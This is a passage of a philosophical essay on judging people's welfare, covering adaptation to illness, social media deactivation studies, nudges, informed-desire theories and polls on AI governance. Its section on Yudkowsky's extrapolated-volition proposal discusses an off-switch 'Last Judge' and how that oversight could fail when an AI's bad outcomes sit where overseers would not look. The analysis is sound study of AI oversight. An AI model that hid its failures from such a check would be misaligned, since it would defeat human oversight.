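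The measured gap of 0.13 might be real, since with 49 pairs the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.23 or more. Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, although those who declined but filled in a short questionnaire reported much the same mood, at 0.74. A more serious worry is that illness may lower people's standards, so that a patient says "very pleasant" where a healthy person would say "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this, because in related work the gap persisted when they used scales with clearer definitions. But *It must be awful for them*, by Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, found that people's own health affected how they rated health conditions.

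Even if the scales match, how well off the patients are depends on what welfare is. A hedonist can say that dialysis does little harm to a typical patient, at least once she has got used to it. An objective list theorist will point out that she spends nine hours a week attached to a machine and may have given up work or travel that mattered to her. Riis and colleagues allow for this, noting that people also value meaning, achievement and identity. A healthy person who dreads dialysis may therefore be right that she would lose things she values, even if she is wrong about her future mood.

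### What former patients remember

Someone who has recovered from an illness has lived in both conditions, so she might seem better placed to compare them than either a patient or a healthy person. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Misremembering colostomies?* with people who had had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. They surveyed 567 members of the public online and 195 patients by post. Of the patients, 100 had since had the operation reversed, which restored normal bowel function.

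In the time trade-off method, people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to be free of a condition. Someone who thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth eight without one values life with a colostomy at 0.8. On this measure, former patients' values for life with a colostomy were much lower than current patients' and were similar to those of people who had never had one.

Having had the condition hadn't brought the former patients' valuations any closer to those of people still living with it. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, which covers colorectal cancer, reports a utility gap of 0.20 between former and current patients. That would mean giving up two more years out of every ten in a time trade-off.

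Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients reconstruct their past from a theory about what it was like. A woman who had a second operation to reverse her colostomy will naturally assume that life with it was bad, and her memories may change to fit. If so, her judgment comes later and draws on more experience than a current patient's, but it is less accurate about what the condition was like.

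The two groups may also have had different experiences. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily hopeless*, followed new colostomy patients for six months, starting a week after surgery, and found that those with permanent colostomies adapted while those who could expect a reversal didn't. Perhaps people waiting to get their old life back don't settle into the new one. The former patients in the 2006 survey had all had reversible colostomies, so they may have accurately remembered a period that really was worse for them. The 2009 finding also means that people can be happier *because* an option has closed, much as in the accounts of adaptive preferences.

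Following the same people over time avoids the problem of comparing different groups. Researchers did this with diabetic patients who had kidney failure and received a new pancreas and kidney. Before the transplant, the patients rated their quality of life at 5.23 on average, and after a successful transplant this rose to 7. When the researchers later asked them to rate their pre-transplant life again, they put it at 3.27 after five months, 3.14 after a year and 3.05 after eighteen months, about two points lower than they had rated it at the time.

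That doesn't settle which rating was right. The patients may have exaggerated afterwards how bad things had been, or they may have forgotten what good health was like until the transplant reminded them. A beeping computer could have recorded how they felt at the time, which would be enough for a hedonist, but it couldn't have measured how much that life was worth compared with a healthy one.

So a judgement isn't better just because it comes later. A current patient knows what her condition feels like now but can be badly wrong about what being healthy is like, as Riis and colleagues found, while a former patient knows what being healthy is like but has to remember the illness. If we always trusted the latest judgement, we would favour a current colostomy patient's opinion over a healthy person's until her colostomy was reversed, and then favour an opinion very close to the healthy person's.

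### Paying people to leave social media

Researchers can use a randomized experiment to study the effects of leaving Facebook, which they can't do for kidney failure. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They paid each person who deactivated $102, according to MindBlog's *Effects of social media on well-being* (2020).

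Economists often measure the benefit of a free service by how much money people would demand to give it up. By that measure, a user who wouldn't give up Facebook for four weeks for less than $102 gets at least $102 of benefit from it in that time, or about $3.60 a day. Taking it away without paying her should make her worse off.

But the people who left reported higher well-being than those who stayed. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news and had less polarised political views. After the four weeks, when they could use Facebook freely again, they used it less than before.

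The price they demanded for leaving Facebook also fell after four weeks without it, by 14% according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual way of valuing such services may overstate how much people benefit from them. That seems right, but a 14% cut would only lower a demand of $102 to about $88.

Their next study was much larger, with about 35,000 participants, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, one for each platform, run before the American election of 2020. Some users deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while a control group did so for only the first week. The researchers combined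 answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into an index. Users who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the controls, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 better.

These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.060 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to a little above the 52nd percentile. The average may hide larger effects on some people, because the Facebook result seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram result from women under 25, though the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. The weeks before a presidential election may also be an unusually good time to be away from social media.

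Dollars can't be converted into standard deviations, so we can't say that people overvalued Facebook by an exact amount. But the price suggests that users lose something by leaving, while the index suggests that they gain.

One explanation is that users mispredict their feelings, as the healthy people did about dialysis. If so, they should demand less once they have tried leaving, and they did, though only slightly. Habit could be another reason, since a person may open an app many times a day without enjoying it much. Users may also want things that the index doesn't measure. Someone might put up with feeling slightly worse to follow the news or hear about a cousin's wedding. The participants who left did know less about the news afterward, and a desire theorist could count that as a loss even though they felt better.

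The experiments also took individuals off a platform their friends still used. A user may demand $102 to leave because leaving *alone* would cut her off from everyone else, but she might happily accept a world in which nobody used Facebook. Neither the price nor the well-being scores measure what she would think of that world.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

A policymaker who wants to respect people's own judgement has to decide which of these judgements to respect. In *Nudge* (2008), Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They meant the phrase to reassure readers that a planner wouldn't impose his own idea of a good life on them.

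Sugden rejects the search for people's "true" preferences. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, he objected that Thaler and Sunstein rely on such preferences, although nobody has an independent way of finding out what they are. So nobody can tell when a person's choice is a mistake by her own standards. For example, a man who eats cake every day may wish he could stop, or he may just like cake.

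Sunstein (2017), in *‘Better Off, as Judged by Themselves’*, answered by dividing nudges into three kinds. Sometimes people already know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as a clear sign helps a traveller find the right platform. Sometimes they lack self-control and welcome help. In the hard cases, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself produces the preference that later seems to justify it.

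*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes his example of a hard case, a woman called Mary. Her employer automatically enrols her in a cheap Bronze health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been the expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred that. Each default makes Mary better off as judged by Mary, so her employer can't use the standard to choose between them.

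Stockholm's charge raises the same difficulty, although it wasn't a nudge, since drivers had to pay it. In 2005 two-thirds of those with an opinion thought they would be better off voting it down, and by 2011 two-thirds would have voted to keep it. A standard based on people's own judgement needs a rule for choosing between these majorities. The later majority has the better claim if the people in it have learned something, but they are in Mary's position if they have only grown used to the charge. The fall in the amount people demanded to leave Facebook is ambiguous in the same way.

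For cases like Mary's, Sunstein suggests either examining people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people actively choose when there is no default. Both are useful. If Mary is rarely ill and short of money, the Bronze plan may well be better for her, and she could see why regardless of which plan she started with.

Sugden (2017) replied that this gives up the original standard's appeal. If Mary's preferences depend on the context, a planner can't use them to decide which context she should be in. If he turns to welfare instead, he needs his own view of what welfare is. If he asks what active choosers prefer, he is picking one more context and giving it special authority. Sugden is right about the hard cases. An employer who consults Mary's medical bills may choose well for her, but he can no longer say he is only following her judgement.

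Sunstein has since accepted a similar limit for life's largest decisions. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because a person might be happy with whichever choice she made. They think comparing welfare might still settle some of these cases, although the two lives may be hard to measure on a common scale.

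Stockholm's referendum came fairly close to the active choice that Sunstein recommends. Voters had lived with the charge for seven months and without it for several weeks before choosing between them. The parties had promised to respect the result, so opponents could have ended the charge for good. The vote didn't prove that the charge had made anyone better off. Eliasson asks whether it would be ethical to advise politicians to introduce unpopular policies because voters will like them afterwards, and he worries that planners could use the fact that preferences change to justify shaping them. A government that skipped the vote and relied on predicted gratitude would be reasoning like the psychiatrist in Rawls's example.

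## The fully informed judge

Someone judging a future in advance may misunderstand it, and someone judging it afterwards may approve only because it has changed her. Many philosophers therefore hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew enough and reasoned well, even though nobody can ask her better-informed self. On this view, a policymaker could discount a rejection that rests on ignorance without imposing his own values. He might also discount gratitude that would vanish once people learned how it came about.

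### Judges who have tried both

John Stuart Mill helped inspire this approach in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he wanted to show that some pleasures are better than others and not just larger. To compare two pleasures, he proposed asking people who had experienced both. If almost all of them clearly preferred one, and not out of moral duty, that was the better pleasure. Mill used this to argue that it is better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. The fool may disagree, but unlike Socrates, he knows only his own side of the question.

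Socrates has surely enjoyed a good dinner, but he has never enjoyed one as the fool does, with no wish to be doing anything else. Some people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower, and Mill explained this by saying that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher kind first. That may be true of some of them, but if a defender of Mill can disqualify every judge who disagrees, the test can never show that Mill was wrong. Experience isn't always enough either. The former colostomy patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but their memories may still have misled them.

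Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, generalizes the idea behind Mill's test: if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her, whatever else is true of the two. Mill's judges were other people, though, and what suits them may not suit the person whose welfare is in question. Later philosophers made the judge a better-informed version of that person. Henry Sidgwick imagined giving her a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to get what she wants.

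### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995), quoting Brandt, describes as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". The person does this without a therapist, by repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind and seeing which desires remain. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after going through this process.

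Brandt required only the information available at the time, as Rosati (1995) notes in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. A smoker in 1850 could therefore finish the therapy still wanting to smoke, because nobody could have told him that smoking causes lung cancer. Loeb thought it implausible to make a person's good depend on the science of his day.

Peter Railton dropped that limit in "Moral Realism" (1986). He starts with an actual person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls the result A+. Railton identifies A's good with what A+ would want *A* to want if A+ were in A's actual situation.

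Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated or that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

Railton asks what A+ would want for A because the two need different things. The informed Lonnie has no use for a doctor, since he already knows what is wrong with him. If Lonnie's good were whatever his informed self wanted *for himself*, seeing a doctor would not be good for Lonnie. But when the informed Lonnie considers what he would want in the actual Lonnie's position, he will want him to see one. Railton was trying to avoid a mistake that philosophers call the conditional fallacy, and the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) discusses whether he succeeded. Rosati calls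 theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

An ideal adviser would help in some of the cases where prior and later judgements differ. If a healthy person dreads dialysis because she expects to be miserable, her informed self would know how dialysis patients actually feel and would correct that part of her objection. The adviser would help Huxley's citizens less, because Lenina already knows that her tastes come from her conditioning, and learning the details might not change them. Brandt and Railton rely on facts and clear thinking to remove bad desires, but a desire that doesn't depend on a false belief can survive both.

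Full information doesn't make people self-interested, either. A fully informed Ana might still put self-government ahead of her cure. Rosati notes that these accounts need refining because an informed person might want some things for herself that aren't part of her own good.

### One judge for every life

To advise someone on how to live, her informed self has to know what each possible life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs the argument by considering the ways such a judge could learn about the lives.

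A fully informed judge could study the possible lives without living them, but she might miss what people can learn only from experience, as Paul argues about parenthood. She could live them one after another and remember each one, but her memories would change how she experienced the later lives. In Sobel's example, someone who has kissed many people can't experience the next kiss as a first kiss. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but her verdicts from different lives might conflict. If she had lived as a monk and as a racing driver, she might have thought in each life that the other was empty.

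Rosati also doubted that one adviser could appreciate very different lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains the point by contrasting such lives with ice cream flavours. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But choosing between caring about other people's feelings and living in "resolute obtuseness" determines which sensibilities she will develop and which she will lose. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

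Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown this adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine her leads to vexing problems. He adds that Rosati's objection applies only to *full* information. If being informed means knowing everything the person herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. Gwern similarly thinks Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes a mistake, which no moral theory could supply.

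A reader of Gwern's summary replied more simply that anyone can tell a day spent reading a good book is better than a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons, without having lived both. People can also make many comparisons that matter in practice this way, such as between life with and without severe pain, but the reply doesn't help much with the monk and the racing driver. Another reader suggested accepting that some lives are incomparable. If some versions of a person's informed self would recommend one life and some the other, neither is better for her, much as there may be no answer to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

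A defender can reasonably say this, but it limits how useful the theory is for judging whole futures. Distant futures differ from the present partly in people's sensibilities. The nobleman of 1500 and his descendants disagree about the sort of thing that informed judges might also disagree about.

### Taking advice from a changed self

Rosati also objects that the informed self may have no authority over the actual person. She thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must be able to empathise with them to understand fully how this affects them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive version of her wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her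 to.

Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* begins from a similar thought, that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her. Sobel had given a reason to expect that a fully informed self's goals would be alien. According to Murphy (1999), he argued in 1994 that the limitations idealisation removes help shape how we value things. A person with one life and a few close friends has reasons to be loyal to them that may not impress someone who has known ten thousand lives. Sobel even suggested that the informed self might despise the actual one and wish her dead. Gwern dismisses this as treating an ideal judge too much like a human being.

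Railton's formula gives some protection, because the adviser has to consider what she would want if she were in the actual person's position. But she still considers this with her own changed outlook. If she thinks that person's condition is pitiful, she may not be a good guide to living well in it.

By 2009 Sobel was defending informed-desire theories against another critic. He called them the most plausible account available, although he still thought the earlier objections were serious. He argued that a good can suit someone before she wants it. If she would love butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, it isn't alien to her just because she has never thought of ordering it. Visitors to a strange city ask locals with similar tastes where to eat, and Sobel thinks it would be weird to refuse to do this because the answer would give them desires they don't yet have.

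This reply is convincing when the person only lacks information about things she would already enjoy. The case of the woman without empathy is different, because her informed self has a capacity she lacks. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting people's personal ideals among their motivations. If the woman wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser tells her how to become what she already wants to be. Rosati's objection still applies if she has no such wish.

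In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that the adviser can't reasonably want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for that person. So the adviser is limited to what she could reliably convey to the actual person. This keeps her advice accessible, but it also means she can't use everything she knows.

### The order in which someone learns the facts

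Even if one judge could take in all the facts, she might reach a different verdict if she learned them in a different order. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, Sobel says, a careful tester would clean the person's palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each and vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste didn't always affect the same flavour.

Those precautions work because the taster stays much the same. But learning about lives can change the learner, as Sobel's example of the first kiss illustrates. Suppose a young man is deciding whether to become a soldier. If he first learns what it is like to lose a friend in battle, he may find later stories about the pride of regimental life repellent. If he learns about the pride first, he may come to see the loss as part of something noble. He could end up with the same facts either way but want different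 things, so there would be no single answer to what he would want if he were fully informed.

How someone presents the facts could also matter. "Nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients die" give the same information, but a patient may be more willing to have the operation after hearing one than the other. Brandt wanted people to represent the facts vividly, but both sentences can be vivid. Sobel counts Velleman, Loeb, Rosati and himself among the critics who doubted that anyone could have a perfect forecast of every life.

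A defender can copy the ice cream tester and count only the verdicts that stay the same in every order. Nobody could test every order, since even ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, but the rule still helps distinguish cases. An informed Lonnie would presumably choose clear fluids whichever facts about his stomach he learned first. The young man's verdict on soldiering might change with the order, in which case the theory gives him no answer.

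### Extrapolating everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole to answer what an AI far more powerful than its makers should try to do. He didn't want the programmers to write their own moral principles into it, because they might be wrong and nobody could correct the mistake later. He proposed that the AI should first work out what humanity would want under better conditions.

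He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred has *decided* on box A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would extrapolate people's volitions roughly as follows:

1. It starts with detailed models of the people alive today.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
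3. It allows for faster and better thinking, so that someone who wants a clumsy plan gets the simpler one she would have found with another week's thought.
4. It moves them closer to the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred but wishes he were free of hatred, the killing isn't part of his volition.
5. It lets them grow up further together, since people normally change their minds through contact with others and not alone in a padded cell.
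6. It checks where these wishes converge and support each other, and leaves options open where they don't.
7. It acts on what they agree about, which may include replacing this whole procedure with something better.

People also have a say in the method, since the AI is supposed to leave out any desire that a person wouldn't want it to count. Yudkowsky's shorter restatement in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes people who know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, and know and control themselves much better than they do now.

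Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong in an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, when a person's volition could turn out in several ways. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a short-distance result once it was explained, would need a long education before agreeing with a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

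The case of the soldier who could learn the facts in two orders involves a lot of spread, and Rosati's objection is largely about distance. Yudkowsky doesn't solve either problem, but he wants the AI to become more cautious as spread and distance grow. It should need much more certainty and agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thinks the AI would have good reason to protect existing cheesecakes from destruction, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. When the confusion is too great, the AI should stop safely instead of guessing.

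A strong, settled wish of 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so agreement isn't simply a majority vote. But nothing guarantees a kind result. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out nice after extrapolation. The other 80% might then let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, because the rule would not harm the 80%. He refused to prevent this by writing in a list of rights, since he thought that would be a way for the programmers to take over the world.

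Railton's adviser considers what is good for one person, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure covers everything people would want, including their moral aims and their wishes for others. Even from a perfect extrapolation, we would therefore learn what humanity would choose on reflection, which may not be what would make people best off.

### The Last Judge

Someone could check the result of the extrapolation before the AI acts on it, in case it has gone wrong. Yudkowsky discusses having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for "tolerance and broad-mindedness", to look at the outcome and "return one bit of information, 1 or 0". The judge can't ask for improvements: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The AI can't act until the judge says yes, so the absence of an objection isn't enough.

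Yudkowsky's original proposal for the Last Judge is more tentative than later discussions, which can make it sound like a fixed part of the plan. He thought a better theory of AI would settle whether anyone needed to look, and he called both looking and not looking serious steps. He introduced the idea by asking whether the past should have a veto over the future, since even a very good future would contain something that would horrify people today.

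That makes a wrongful veto an obvious risk. In Yudkowsky's hardest example, a future civilisation decides that babies should develop in whatever way their own minds would take them, even if they never become anything like human adults. The judge would see weeping parents, read the philosophers' justifications, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky neither expected nor wanted this outcome, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right. The judge has to tell moral progress from a moral mistake, but may feel the same horror at both.

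He says much less about the opposite error, in which the judge approves a bad future because it is attractive, though his own examples show how it could happen. In *With Folded Hands*, a story he mentions, robots protect people from pain and distress but leave them no liberty. A judge who saw only healthy, comfortable people might approve this future. In the world where the selfish 80% get their way, the judge might visit free and prosperous cities without ever seeing the beings suffering inside private computers. This error is especially likely when the AI has chosen the future by working out what people want, because its failures will tend to be where people wouldn't look or wouldn't mind.

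An invented example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose that 80 of every 100 outcomes that reach the judge are good. If she vetoes 40% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones, she passes 48 good futures and 6 bad ones, so a future she approves has an 89% chance of being good, up from 80%. But she also vetoes 32 good futures to stop 14 bad ones. That is better than approving everything only if a bad future is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a good one is good, with both measured against what happens if the AI never runs. Now suppose that the bad futures are mostly attractive, so she vetoes only 30% of them. She then passes 48 good futures and 14 bad ones, and a future she approves has a 77% chance of being good, which is lower than the 80% chance if she approved everything.

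Yudkowsky argued that a rejection leaves humanity no worse off, but that depends on nobody else building something worse in the meantime. He also thought the programmers could reasonably try again after a rejection, up to about three times, but beyond that they would be searching for a future that suited them.

If the judge is taught what the extrapolated people know so that she can understand what she sees, she may also come to think as they do. She would then probably repeat the mistakes she is there to catch. If she isn't taught, she can catch mistakes that they can't see, but she will also object to things only because they are strange. A later forum post, *The proposal to add a Last Judge to an AI*, discusses versions in which the person with the off switch is extrapolated too, and argues that this doesn't make it any less urgent to work out what the AI should aim at.

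A narrower task would suit a present-day judge better. She could look only for things she is competent to recognise, such as whether people are in agony or whether they can leave, without judging whether she would like to live there. Yudkowsky comes close to this in one passage, where the judge only "checks it makes sense". A judge with this narrower task would wrongly veto fewer futures, but she could still miss well-hidden suffering, and she would no longer be approving the future as a whole.

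### Approval or another standard

The philosopher David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why anyone should correct people's desires if desires are what make things good. He compared desires to a watch. We replace a watch's batteries because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and we would have no reason to fix it. Similarly, if we want to know what people would choose with more information because they would be better at detecting what is good for them, then something other than their choice makes it good. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises the same question about Railton's view, whether something is good for a person because her idealised self would choose it, or her idealised self would choose it because it is good for her.

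Sobel replied that the correction has a different purpose, to give people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. If someone wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, her desire is in a sense for the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Correcting that picture lets her desire respond to the actual marriage, and doing so doesn't require anyone to know in advance whether the marriage would be good for her.

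This answers Enoch when the person learns the facts but keeps her values. Lonnie wants to feel better, and if someone explained why he should drink something else, he would agree at once. His informed approval is still recognisably his, and it is a better test of his welfare than his craving for milk. Fumagalli distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones and defends only theories based on informed preferences.

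Idealisation replaces approval with another standard when it also changes what the person cares about. Someone has to decide whether her better self would have more empathy, or less attachment to her religion, and those decisions may determine her verdict. A theorist who gives her more empathy because empathy is good for people is using an objective list, and could defend that list directly without the imaginary judge. One reader of Gwern's summary recommended something like this, saying that if we understood why informed people want fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, we could look for those things in a life and "kick away the ladder" of informed selves.

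For the same reason, a claim that people would approve of a future if they understood it needs its own evidence. Nobody can interview the informed versions of these people, but someone who makes the claim might offer evidence about approval by showing that people change their minds when they learn a particular fact, as an informed Lonnie would. If she argues instead that any informed person would want the future because it contains health and friendship, she has given a view about welfare and assumed that approval follows.

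Idealised approval isn't permission either. Yudkowsky held that among human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at guessing what others would want and interfere too readily. He made an exception for a powerful AI, which he thought would be hardly better than a murderer if it granted Fred a deadly wish after warning him. But he also denied that humanity's extrapolated volition would have any moral authority, and he felt no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. If an informed Lonnie would want water, that is a good reason to offer the actual Lonnie some, but it doesn't give anyone the right to make him drink it.

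## Polls about government by AI

Pollsters asked many people about AI in 2025 and 2026, though polls can't show what people would think if they were better informed. Some questions measure approval of developing the technology, some measure preferences between ways of controlling it, and others measure how much people expect to gain from it. Few pollsters have asked directly about government by AI. All the answers are prior judgements, since nobody has lived under such a government.

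### Whether companies should build it

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

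The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety with people who would never accept it. For "expert-level" AI the institute separated the two groups, and 40% wanted to wait for proof while 17% said never, so most of the objectors were setting a condition. That condition is easy to agree to because the question omits the possible downsides of waiting, such as later cures for diseases or a rival country developing the AI first.

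In the same survey, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A year later, after much alarming news about AI, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about a pause for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted one, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. Yet 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The difference in wording seems a likelier explanation for the lower figure than a softening of public opinion.

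Other recent polls found disapproval of how AI is being developed. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But a person could hold both opinions and still want a safe AI system to run the country one day.

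### Who should control it

Other surveys asked how people would prefer AI to be controlled. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research organisation RAND conducted in spring 2025. Asked how important it was that "a responsible entity" oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% answered 6 or more out of 10, though few people would object to an overseer described as responsible.

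The researchers then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People could pick the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and his co-authors treat this answer as no opinion, but some of these people may have had a firm opinion that they trusted nobody on the list, which in Brams and Sanver's terms would mean putting the bar before the first name.

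More than half of those who picked a way of managing AI chose one of the two partnerships. This result covers only their first choices, so it doesn't establish how many Americans would find a partnership acceptable. AI itself wasn't on the list, so anyone who would trust an AI system more than any human institution couldn't say so.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured preference and approval separately. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to work out how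 much each affected people's choices.

People chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, by 12 percentage points. They also favoured governments and international rules, but by only about a quarter as much. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. Allowing for this, the safety proposal won about 60% of the time when the aims differed. That majority is smaller than surveys find when people don't have to give anything up for safety.

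People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. On the whole, they approved of regulation that promotes innovation but preferred regulation that promotes safety, so supporters of either could cite the study accurately.

The pooled result also leaves out differences between countries. In China the preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms to governments, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones.

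### Whether AI should decide

The best-known figure on government by AI dates from 2019. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that a quarter of respondents said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The Spanish university polled 2,500 adults that January, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*. But 70% also wanted politicians to take strong measures against automation. Some of the support for AI probably came from dissatisfaction with politicians.

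In 2021 IE University asked a different question, and its *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports 51% support. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* describes the proposal as reducing the number of parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. Someone who only wanted fewer politicians could have said yes to that. By *European Tech Insights 2025*, the university's researchers no longer asked about government by AI. The nearest question was about work, and 90.3% said they would rather have a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes than a flawless AI one.

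The closest recent equivalent is an American poll of likely voters aged 18 to 39, which Rasmussen Reports described in December 2025 in *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, and the Christian Post's *Survey* puts the sample at 1,496. Two other surveys asked about AI making decisions, though not as the government. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI around the world, questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026.

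| Survey | What people agreed to or chose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | They would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country | 25% |
| IE University, 2021 | Fewer members of parliament, with an algorithm taking the seats | 51% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | AI with authority over most public policy decisions | 41% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% |
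| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | AI deciding community questions for them, as their favourite arrangement | 3.7% |
| Rutgers, 2026 | AI making the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans or parole | under 10% |

A journalist could use this table to report either that half the public wants AI in parliament or that hardly anyone wants it to decide anything. Age explains little of the difference between 41% and 3.7%, because two-thirds of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants were under 35. The choices offered probably explain more. Rasmussen asked about a single proposal, to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give it to AI. In the Global Dialogues, people could choose among several arrangements, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. A voter who dislikes her present lawmakers could, without contradiction,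 support the Rasmussen proposal and still prefer an AI that helps her decide.

Reporters can also add details that weren't in the poll question. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that 41% of young voters would hand policy to an AI "capable of running the government more efficiently". The question printed in the article refers only to AI continuing to improve, not to efficiency.

Even figures for nearly identical questions can be hard to compare. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in an earlier Global Dialogues round, nearly 38% thought AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for the comparison with "local elected representatives". The word "local" may have affected the answers, or the two figures may have been calculated differently, so it would be unwise to infer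 a trend.

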